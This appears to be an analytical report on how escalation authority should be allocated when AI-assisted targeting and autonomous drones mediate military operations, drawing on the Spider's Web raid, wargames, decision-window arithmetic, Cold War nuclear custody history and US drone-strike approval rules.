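# Who should hold escalation authority when AI systems mediate military operations

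## Escalation, authority and the place of AI in the chain of command

Escalation authority is the recognised right to order or permit an action that is likely to make a war larger or more intense. States have always had to decide who holds it, and during the Cold War they set unusually detailed rules for nuclear weapons, covering who could release a weapon, on whose orders, and what would happen if nobody could reach the president. The question is open again because software now does much of the work that leads up to a strike. It finds objects in satellite images, proposes targets and matches them with weapons, and in some drones it completes the attack with no one at the controls.

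One Ukrainian operation illustrates most of the difficulties in deciding who should hold escalation authority. On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) remotely opened the roofs of wooden cabins on cargo trucks near four Russian air bases and flew 117 small drones out of them. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of aircraft hit at more than 40. President Volodymyr Zelensky and the head of the SBU were reportedly close to the planning and the real-time coordination. The pilots steered the drones from far away over Russia's mobile-phone networks, and an open-source autopilot kept each drone level when commands arrived late.

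Some of the drones then lost their signal. The SBU said, in a statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes, that these drones continued the mission along a planned route using artificial intelligence. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* adds that the warheads activated automatically on reaching their targets. But Janes thought that operators probably took manual control for the final approach, and CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone had carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own. There is good evidence that drones flew on without a human link, but little evidence of what aimed them over the last few metres.

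Ukraine's leaders decided to attack part of Russia's nuclear-capable force. Whether to go through with the attack on a particular aircraft at a particular minute was a separate decision, and nobody in Kyiv could make it once a drone had lost contact. Either decision could have changed the course of the war.

### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The study followed a 2004 war game that escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. Under this definition, an act is escalatory if either side sees it that way, whatever the size of the explosion, and the attacker often has to guess how the other side will see it.

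The bomber raid shows how hard it can be to predict an opponent's response. Keith Kellogg, the US envoy for Ukraine, said that the risk of escalation was "going way up", according to Reuters' *Trump envoy says risk levels 'going way up'* (2025). Meduza's *Trump’s special envoy warns Ukraine’s ‘bold attack’ on Russian air bases* (2025) reports his reasoning that a country that attacks part of an opponent's nuclear triad (its bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) cannot know what the opponent will do. Moscow's first public response was muted, although Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* notes that Russia had also reacted quietly to earlier strikes on nuclear-capable systems, as long as Ukraine used its own drones. Kyiv therefore had some grounds for expecting restraint, but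 no guarantee of it.

RAND describes three ways a conflict can escalate, each with a different remedy. In deliberate escalation, a state intensifies the conflict on purpose to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning. The remedy is deterrence. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not see the act as escalatory, while its enemy does. The remedy is to learn the enemy's thresholds and state one's own. Accidental escalation comes from mistakes, such as bombing the wrong target or straying across a border, and from leaders who set poor rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire) or fail to enforce them. Training, clear rules and firm command reduce that risk but do not remove it.

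AI-assisted targeting most affects the risk of inadvertent and accidental escalation. A staff that works through more targets in a day has less time to ask what each one means to the enemy, or whether a building is still what the file describes. RAND calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but adds that technology allowing a force to fight with more speed, range and lethality also allows it to cross escalation thresholds faster.

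The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This gives reason to doubt scenarios in which a faulty algorithm starts a world war. It is much less reassuring about a war already under way, where leaders have authorised the fighting and subordinates choose thousands of targets within it.

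### The right to act and the ability to act

Authority is a person's right to give a particular order, as recognised by others in the chain of command. Ability is physical or technical power, and a person can have either without the other. American nuclear doctrine uses separate terms for the two. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that "nuclear command and control" means the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, while "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) covers the means of exercising it: facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

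In the bomber raid, the authority to stop the attack did not always come with the ability to stop it once the drones were in flight. Zelensky had the right to call the attack off at any moment, but he could no longer stop a drone that had lost its signal. Whoever ran the Russian mobile networks could have cut the pilots' link, despite having no recognised say in a Ukrainian operation. An organisation chart would have shown Zelensky's authority correctly, but not the limit on his control or the network operators' ability to interfere.

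Nuclear planners faced a harder version of this problem. They wanted weapons that would always work when a legitimate order came, even after a surprise attack, and would never work by accident or without proper authorisation. This is known as the always/never problem, and it is difficult because measures that serve one demand tend to weaken the other. Eisenhower gave advance instructions to commanders in case they could not reach the president, so that weapons could still be used. Coded locks inside the weapons helped prevent unauthorised use. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. Some measures that tighten civilian control make the other two demands harder to reconcile. If only the president may release a weapon, for example, an enemy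 might prevent its use by killing the president first.

A drone's settings involve the same choice. A drone that flies on when jamming cuts its link meets the "always" demand, while one that turns back or ditches meets the "never" demand but may seldom reach a target if the enemy jams heavily. Yet the balance differs from the nuclear case. Ukraine sent 117 drones that cost, on CSIS's figures, between $600 and $1,000 each, so no single drone had to work. The "always" demand, which persuaded Cold War governments to accept a good deal of risk, is weak for one cheap attack drone among many. It is much stronger for a defensive system with seconds to stop a missile. The strength of the "never" demand depends on what the weapon might hit, and it is strong when the target is a nuclear-capable bomber.

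The political scientist Peter Feaver named the two broad ways of organising control. Under assertive control, authority and ability both stay at the top, and subordinates can do little until leaders release both. This fails when leaders are dead, cut off or slow to act. Under delegative control, leaders pass both down to field commanders and trust their judgment, which fails when someone lower down misreads the situation or exceeds the instructions.

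In ordinary operations, militaries strongly favour delegating authority, for good reasons. Feaver and Geers quote retired US Air Force general Dave Deptula's 2014 advice to "delegate engagement authority to the lowest possible level", meaning to the people who can see what is going on. These conventional forces have been the main adopters of AI targeting, and they have applied the same habits of delegation to it. But whether a weapon is nuclear or conventional is a poor guide to whether its use can escalate a conflict. Spider's Web, for example, used small drones with conventional explosives and damaged a nuclear-capable force.

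### A strike, step by step

Militaries call the sequence from first detection to final effect the kill chain. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists the six steps in American doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Dividing the chain into seven steps shows AI's part more clearly, because it separates proposing a target from approving it. At each step, software may give a person information or a recommendation, or it may act itself.

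Detection is the oldest use, and at this step AI provides information. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone video frame by frame. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes how Maven has since grown into a system for targeting and battle management, with the software company Palantir reportedly its main contractor. The system scans satellite feeds for troop movements and possible targets.

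In classification, a person or a machine decides what the detected object is. Maven includes models that recognise objects in satellite imagery. Here too, the models only provide information, but every later step depends on the label. On the first day of the US campaign against Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the toll as 175 dead. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, which fenced it off sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. On that account, the error was in an outdated record. Defense One also infers, reasonably, that targeting had moved faster than people could check the data.

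Target nomination puts an object on the list of things to strike. At this stage AI makes recommendations, with Maven cross-referencing classified and open sources to generate candidates. Sources differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran war. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Either way, the combined system recommends targets at scale. Pigman reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and, after three weeks, a steady 300 to 500 a day. The first day's figure averages one target every minute and a half, but planners build databases of thousands of possible targets in advance, so it does not show that anyone approved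 a target in that time.

A specialist known as a weaponeer traditionally matches targets with the available munitions. Maven now does this matching too, and recommends options to a commander based on the aircraft and missiles available.

Authority is supposed to be visible at the approval step. A lawyer advises the commander. Summers notes that British doctrine also provides a policy adviser, so that the legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike and the policy adviser answers whether it should. Escalation is mostly a question for the policy adviser, because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or bring in a third party. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's *Absolutely a weapons system* describes the Pentagon's policy on autonomy as looser, requiring only "appropriate levels of human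 judgment over the use of force". If both accounts are right, humans currently select the targets, but the autonomy policy alone would not guarantee it.

In the American process that Defense One describes, AI shapes what the approver sees but does not approve targets. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that formal authority can stay intact while algorithms determine which information is visible and which courses of action look feasible. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

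Engagement is the firing of the weapon, and here practice varies most. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports an arrangement, described by Palantir representatives, in which a person approves the target, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows how little the last human in the chain may have left to do. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets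 within a selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to autonomous weapons. Maven, by contrast, is a decision-support system, whose output goes to a human who decides.

Damage assessment is the last step in the kill chain, and it often starts a new one. Maven assesses strike damage for the commander, and a finding that a target survived is also an argument for striking it again.

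*Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) observes that an interruption at any stage can break the process. Engineers usually treat this as a weakness, but it is also a safeguard against escalation, because wherever the chain needs a person to act, that person can stop it. Automation removes some of those stages. It does not affect the earlier decisions about which country to attack, which classes of target to allow and what to put on the no-strike list. Software that recognises the fuel tanks of a Tu-95 bomber contains no information about how Moscow would interpret the loss of the bomber. If nobody considers that before launch, it is unlikely to be considered at any later step.

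### Who claims a say

Political leaders have the oldest claim, because they answer for the war as a whole. Commanders claim authority because they are closer to events and can act in time. Allied and supplier states also have a claim, because they may share the consequences. After the bomber raid, a Russian foreign ministry spokesperson alleged that the West had supported it, and a deputy foreign minister urged Washington and London to respond in a way that would stop further escalation.

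Vendors are newer claimants to escalation authority. CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* (2026) reports that the American firm Shield AI has played a growing part in Ukraine's campaign inside Russia. Such a company holds no military commission and does not answer to voters, yet the operation may depend on its product. It may also want to limit how the customer uses that product, as Anthropic did when it told the Pentagon not to use its model for fully automated strikes.

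An automated system holds no rights, so giving it authority can only mean that a person has permitted it to act without further approval. Summers gives the example of automated air defence, which completes engagements without human intervention, but within a narrow envelope and against parameters that a human set beforehand. A person made the decision to fire in advance, in general terms, for cases not yet seen. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", a statement that Shanahan cites with approval. That leaves open which humans hold the authority, and this matters to adversaries too. Watson argues that deterrence depends on opponents understanding who decides and where escalation authority resides. If they cannot tell whether a strike came from a president,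 a colonel or a setting on a drone, they have to guess how much intent was behind it.

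## Listing the decisions that can escalate and the time each allows

Before a government can allocate escalation authority, it must list every decision in an operation that the other side could read as escalation. Adversaries react to particular acts, such as a flight path, a choice of target, a shoot-down or a reprisal, and each follows from someone's decision. Staff can then sort the decisions by whether anyone can reverse them, how much they matter politically, how often they come up and how much time there is to make them.

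### Writing the list

The kill chain is a reasonable starting point, but it omits decisions made before detection and after damage assessment. Before a mission, planners choose how close to a border a drone may fly and what it does if it loses its link. After a loss, commanders choose whether to retaliate and whether to recover the wreckage. In *Wargame of Drones*, the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) describes players who realised that entering another state's territory to collect a crashed aircraft would itself escalate the conflict.

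Software settings belong on the list too. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. An adversary who detected such a change might see it as a threat, even though an engineer might consider it a technical matter.

Someone also has to read the list as the adversary would. Burgess Laird gives an example, set around 2030, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad during a conventional campaign to expel Russian invaders from the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks. Moscow could see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still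 had them. A planner who listed the operation only as "suppress air defences" would have left out the risk of nuclear escalation.

Reversibility can change during a mission. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command, notes that leaders can recall bombers but cannot disable an intercontinental missile after launch. Operators can likewise recall a drone while its link works, but may be unable to stop it once jamming cuts the link. The list should therefore record the last point at which someone can stop each act. It should also record how often each decision arises, because frequency limits how senior the decision-maker can be. The decision window matters most where the enemy sets the deadline, since a state planning its own attack can usually take its time.

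### How states respond when they lose a drone

Political consequence is the hardest of the four criteria to estimate. The best experimental evidence covers only one kind of event, the shooting down of a drone.

Lin-Greenberg ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Each team of three to five acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Lin-Greenberg assigned the teams at random and kept the rest of the scenario identical.

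All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical conclusions from so few games, but this split would be unlikely if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, random assignment would put those three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

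The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to deter another attack. One team proposed a show of force near the disputed border. Another planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened strikes if Katunia fired again. The first incident had stayed small because no pilots were at risk, but the escorts would have put pilots beside the next likely target.

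The games compared the loss of an uncrewed aircraft with the loss of one whose four crew members died, so they could not show whether the crew's presence or their deaths made the difference. A survey of 158 US military officers helped separate the two. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

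These results cover a narrow case. The participants were American, the games had no live opponent, and the drone was alone and unarmed. Nobody had to respond to a swarm, or to an armed drone that had just killed someone. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken after repeated losses, and sooner in states with small fleets.

Several real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to ditch it. The United States protested and continued its flights. None of these incidents was a controlled experiment, and the two Turkish cases differed in more than whether a pilot was aboard.

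In the best-known case, Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk on 20 June 2019. The World (2022) credits the use of a drone with keeping the incident from becoming a wider war, and Donald Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. American forces had also prepared airstrikes, but Trump called them off, by his own account ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that about 150 people might die. Restraint therefore depended on a president who asked about casualties while there was still time to stop the strikes.

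Russian drones over Poland raised a different question about whether the defender would fire. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, counted 19 breaches in one night and said Polish and NATO air forces judged them deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, according to DW (2025). Polish and allied forces shot down four of the drones, according to Sikorski's figures as reported by Good Morning America (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that Prime Minister Donald Tusk called this the first time since the 2022 invasion that a NATO member had destroyed Russian military assets in the alliance's airspace.

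The political response was limited. According to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025), Poland asked to consult its allies, and Tusk said there was no reason to speak of a state of war. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" whatever Russia had intended, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. TWZ (2025) identified some of the drones as Gerberas, which can serve as attack drones or decoys, but even after the incursion it could not establish whether these were armed.

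When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace the same month, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* uses the contrast to introduce Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which argues that drones have added rungs to the escalation ladder. When an aircraft has no crew, its owner is less likely to retaliate if it is shot down, but the defender is more willing to fire and the owner is more willing to send it. Lin-Greenberg warns of moral hazard, because leaders who regard drones as cheap may start more confrontations. He describes the trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

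The RAND wargame turned out worse. In the scenario, as lead author Yuna Wong describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominates the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. The machines escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage, though the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anybody caring. Then people died in the game, and Wong recalls that "It was a different game after that." A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

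The two sets of games are compatible. Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to think about one lost machine, while RAND's players faced many machines reacting to each other faster than people could follow. The loss of a drone does seem to let leaders hold back, as long as nobody dies and they have time to think. It is therefore useful to ask, for each decision on the list, how likely it is to kill someone and how quickly the other side's systems will respond.

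### Testing the nuclear comparison

Nuclear release is the usual model for thinking about escalation authority. The table compares it with seven other decisions. The entries are rough judgements that a staff would need to redo for its own operation.

| Decision | Can anyone reverse it? | Political consequence | How often it arises | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a nuclear missile | Not after launch | Extreme | Almost never | Minutes, if under attack |
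| Strike nuclear-capable bombers or their command network | Only before impact, with a working link | Very high | Rarely | Days or more |
| Shoot down a crewed aircraft | No | High | Rarely | Minutes |
| Retaliate for a lost drone | Until the weapons arrive | Moderate to high | Occasionally | Hours or days |
| Shoot down an intruding drone | No | Usually low | Often | Minutes |
| Send a reconnaissance drone near a border | Yes, with a working link | Usually low | Daily | Hours |
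| Approve one more target in a continuing war | Until the weapon arrives | Usually low, sometimes very high | Hundreds of times a day | Varies |
| Set what a drone does when it loses its link | Until launch | Depends on the target | Once per mission | Days |

A conventional attack on nuclear-capable forces resembles nuclear release in most of the ways that matter for authority. It is rare and cannot be undone, and any head of government would recognise it as a political act. It also allows more time than nuclear release under attack, because the attacker chooses when to strike and can ask for permission first. Authority to shoot down a crewed aircraft is harder to assign, because the stakes are high and the officer on duty may have only minutes to decide.

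Most drone and targeting decisions, by contrast, come up constantly and are fairly small, and the other side may not be able to tell what they mean. Remote operation adds to the uncertainty. Breaking Defense (2024), describing a tabletop exercise about uncrewed fleets in the South China Sea, notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) applies Thomas Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" to AI-enabled war as a whole. Schelling's idea is that a state can put pressure on an opponent by creating a risk that neither side fully controls. Johnson argues that speed, misinformation and the loss of human agency add more chance to any crisis between nuclear powers, and that the extra risk outweighs anything a state could gain by exploiting it. This is a serious warning, though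 Johnson concedes that the argument is mostly deductive. It offers little help with the hundreds of lesser decisions that a force makes on an ordinary day of war.

There is a strong case that the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads. A president can keep personal authority over nuclear release because the question almost never comes up. In the Iran war, roughly 400 targets were struck a day, and a leader who spent five minutes on each would need more than 33 hours to review one day's targets. A government that copied the nuclear rule would have to slow the war drastically or let the leader approve lists of targets without reviewing each one.

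The comparison with nuclear release also draws attention to one decision, when the danger may lie in many small ones that don't resemble it. Suppose that each strike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting something the enemy treats as a threshold, such as an embassy or a visiting foreign general. A force making 400 strikes a day carries out 12,000 in a month. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.9999^12,000, or about 70 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a risk that looks negligible to the person approving one target may be unacceptable to the government.

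Small acts can add up to escalation even when none of them is a mistake. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by more than 9 per cent in five minutes. Each sale could be sensible for the seller and still make the fall worse. The article suggests measuring escalation by the growth in combatants, fronts and types of weapon, and pausing offensive AI systems on all sides when the measure rises too fast. It notes that a battlefield has no equivalent of the New York Stock Exchange, a central authority that can halt everyone at once. A single government could still keep such a count of its own actions and require a senior decision when the total passes a set level.

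The enemy sets no deadline for most of the offensive decisions in the table. Nuclear language can also make these decisions seem urgent, because people associate nuclear decisions with a president who has minutes to act. This false urgency can make it seem natural to give authority to whoever is fastest.

Conventional drones might bring on a nuclear crisis in Kaliningrad, and defenders of the nuclear comparison are right to point to that danger. It comes from the target and how Moscow would interpret the attack, both of which a staff will find by examining the decision itself. The nuclear precedents are useful for the few decisions that share their features, but they are a poor guide to drones or AI as a class.

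### Calculating the time to decide

The decision window is the time until the attack arrives, minus the time needed to recognise the attack, send the report up the chain of command and the order back down, and put the response into effect.

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental missile at 15 to 30 minutes. Submarine-launched, regional and hypersonic missiles may allow only a few minutes. Officials spend part of that time in a series of conferences, where they assess the warning, then coordinate a response, and finally oversee the transmission of orders. If it takes five minutes each to confirm the attack with a second sensor, to assemble and brief the president, and to send the order and launch, the president has 15 minutes to decide with 30 minutes' warning and none with 15. Officials need time to confirm the attack because early-warning systems have produced false alarms.

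The deadline depends on the response as well as on the missile. Those 15 minutes matter if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed. Hays notes that a government can also ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards, which submarines make possible. The president then does not have to decide before impact, but the system for sending orders must survive. Hays suggests that AI could leave more time for discussion by making warning data clearer, while Laird expects fast autonomous weapons to shorten the time for political decisions.

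The same arithmetic works for drones. During a crisis, radar at an air base near a border might detect forty drones 30 km away, flying towards the base at 180 km/h. They cover 3 km a minute, so they would arrive in ten minutes.

Suppose the radar crew needs two minutes to identify the objects, the report takes one minute to reach the commander, and the order takes one minute to reach the weapons. The defences can stop ten drones a minute, so they need four minutes to stop forty. These steps take eight minutes in total, which leaves the commander two minutes to decide.

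| Minutes before arrival | Distance from the base | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 km | Radar detects the drones |
| 8 | 24 km | The crew finishes classifying them |
| 7 | 21 km | The report reaches the commander |
| 5 | 15 km | The commander must have decided |
| 4 | 12 km | The weapons start firing |
| 0 | 0 km | Any surviving drones arrive |

Small changes in these conditions can greatly alter the time left for a decision. If the commander has to consult the capital and that takes two minutes, no time is left. If the drones fly low and the radar first detects them at 20 km, they arrive in 6 minutes 40 seconds, which is 80 seconds too short for the defence even if the decision takes no time. A sensor that detects them at 60 km gives 20 minutes' notice and leaves 12 for the decision, six times the original two minutes. Doubling the number of drones that the defences can stop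 each minute would add only two minutes. On these figures, placing a sensor further out may be the best way to keep a senior person in charge.

The calculation assumes that every shot stops a drone and that the weapons can reach 12 km. It also assumes that two minutes is enough to tell attack drones from decoys or a friendly aircraft that has strayed into the area. If the crew needs longer, the commander has to choose between firing with less information and stopping fewer drones.

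The commander has two minutes to decide whether to shoot down drones over the base. Whether to strike the country that sent them is a separate decision with much greater political consequences, and it can wait until after the drones arrive. The government can first find out who launched them and whether anyone has died. Deciding whether to attack a launch site that is still sending drones is more urgent, because every minute of delay may allow another wave. The list should give that attack its own entry and decision window.

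## Deciding what political leaders keep for themselves

Once a government has listed the decisions that could widen a war, its political leaders have to choose which ones to make themselves. The United States first faced that choice with the atomic bomb, and for a few years its civilian leaders kept nearly all control over it. The president decided whether to use the bomb, and a civilian agency held the weapons.

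### Civilian custody of the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five full-time civilian commissioners, and put it in charge of developing, making and storing atomic weapons. The army handed over its stockpile in the last weeks of that year. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense [Atomic Energy], 1978) reports that supporters of the Act expected civilian control to attract scientists and reassure other countries, and believed that civilians answerable to the president should control so powerful a weapon.

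Custody of atomic bombs was separate from the authority to use them. In May 1948, military officials proposed a definition of custody to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that covered accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and research. President Harry Truman had taken control of their use in August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the army's chief of staff ordered that no more be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. Custody still determined whether the armed forces could carry out an atomic attack, because they had the bombers but no atomic bombs until the AEC released them.

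No officer is known to have tried to seize a bomb in those years, so nobody can say how much unauthorised use the arrangement prevented. It did keep the bombs in the United States when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948. Truman warned Moscow by sending B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but no commander in Europe received a nuclear weapon.

The armed forces argued that this divided responsibility would fail in an emergency. General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, wrote that putting a function under two masters left "room for failure to act on an essential matter", more from confusion than ill will. He added that crews needed to know the weapons they would use. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complex for soldiers to maintain and improve. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal,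 doubted that instant access would help forces with no experience of handling the bombs. Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman for custody of the stockpile in July 1948. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world.

In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 atomic bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. The shortage of bombs came from limited production, not from civilian custody. But civilian custody did require the two organisations to write and rehearse a complicated procedure for transferring weapons in an emergency, which would have taken time at the start of a war.

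By 1950 civilian custody depended heavily on the military. At one storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had 11 people and the military about 500, including two assembly teams and some 200 guards. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the garrison from taking the weapons by force. Soldiers also inspected and maintained the bombs under AEC supervision, and the AEC had neither the staff nor a plan to do without them. Because soldiers already did this work, the technical objection to a transfer no longer applied.

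The Korean War then made distance a pressing problem. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the military store the non-nuclear parts of bombs in England, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the nuclear capsules in the United States, ready to be flown out on the president's order. This was a sensible compromise because it shortened the time to a first strike while civilians still held the part that made a nuclear explosion possible.

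In April 1951 Truman transferred a small number of nuclear weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the Air Force's chief of staff, who held them as the president's personal representative. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, had expected to advise on any such request alongside the secretaries of state and defence, but Truman had decided before Dean reached the White House.

The Pentagon gained full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites in 1959 and custody of the rest in the 1960s. The AEC could not keep custody of large stockpiles at hundreds of sites, and Lilienthal had admitted in 1948 that it could not do so at overseas bases. Newer designs also sealed the nuclear material inside the bomb, which left no separate capsule for a civilian to hold.

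The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, but it also let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The Pentagon's general counsel pointed this out in April 1950, and presidents gave up civilian custody largely through their own directives.

A defence minister who must approve every target could end up in the AEC's position at Baker. Officers and software may find the targets, describe them and choose the weapons. If the minister has no staff to check this work, the minister holds the authority but depends entirely on the people it is supposed to restrain.

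### One president and no second signature

As custody of nuclear weapons passed to the military, civilian control came to depend on the president's authority over their use. The National Security Council (1956) stated the policy in a paragraph that Dwight Eisenhower approved. The United States would treat nuclear weapons as part of its general arsenal and use them "as authorized by the President", who would also decide on any advance authorization. If time allowed and no attack was under way, the government should consult its allies first.

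One reason to keep such decisions with an elected leader is that voters can remove a president who starts a disastrous war, but they can't remove a general. A leader may also know things about the crisis that a commander does not. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, John F. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 27 October a missile shot one down and killed the pilot. Kennedy held back, and that evening Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. An air commander who carried out the agreed reprisal could have wrecked a settlement without knowing about the negotiations.

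Reserving decisions can cause delays, and leaders may take over work that others do better. Lyndon Johnson chose bombing targets in North Vietnam with a few advisers over Tuesday lunches, and many officers thought his restrictions put pilots in danger for little gain. But Johnson was also trying to keep China from entering the war as it had in Korea, and Chinese armies stayed out of the ground fighting in the South. He had good reason to decide how close to China the bombers could fly, but there seems to be much less reason for a president to choose which of two bridges to bomb.

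The most serious objection is that the leader may be unfit, misinformed or reckless. Under American law, a president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but the defence secretary has no veto. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's last defence secretary, later said that he had told commanders in August 1974 to check any unusual order with him, a safeguard the law did not provide.

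Civilian custody had provided a weak version of that safeguard. While the AEC held the capsules, civilian officials outside the military chain had to release them before anyone could use a bomb. These officials had no veto either, because the president could order the release, but they would have known about it and could have objected. Requiring a second person's formal consent would be a stronger safeguard. Getting that consent would be hard in the few minutes before incoming missiles land, but much easier when the president is considering a first strike and has hours or days to decide.

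### Moving drone-strike approval up and down the chain

Since 2013, American presidents have repeatedly changed who approves drone strikes and raids against suspected terrorists outside active war zones. The weapons and missions stayed broadly similar, so these changes are closer to a test of where authority should sit than most historical cases are.

| Rules | Who approved | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
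| Barack Obama, 2013 | Senior officials reviewed each nomination; the president decided if they disagreed or the target was an American | A continuing, imminent threat to Americans; near certainty of no civilian deaths |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | The president approved a plan for each country; commanders chose targets within it | No need for an individual to pose an imminent threat; exceptions allowed to the civilian standard |
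| Joe Biden, 2022 | The president approved adding a person to the target list | Near certainty about the target and about civilians; exemption for defending American and partner forces |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | Commanders again, with wider choice of targets | Fewer limits on whom they could strike, according to CBS News |

Obama's written rules for strikes were less centralised than their reputation suggests. If the relevant cabinet-level officials all agreed, the head of the agency proposing the strike could approve it after notifying the president. If they disagreed, the decision went to the president. This saves a leader's time for doubtful cases, as long as officials feel free to disagree.

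Somalia provides the clearest evidence on how approval rules affect the pace of strikes. US Africa Command counted about 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019, after Trump loosened the rules. When Biden took office in January 2021, he required White House approval under interim rules, and the next strike came on 20 July. The New York Times reported that the White House had turned down several requests from Africa Command in the meantime. Strikes rose above 100 in 2025, after Trump returned authority to commanders.

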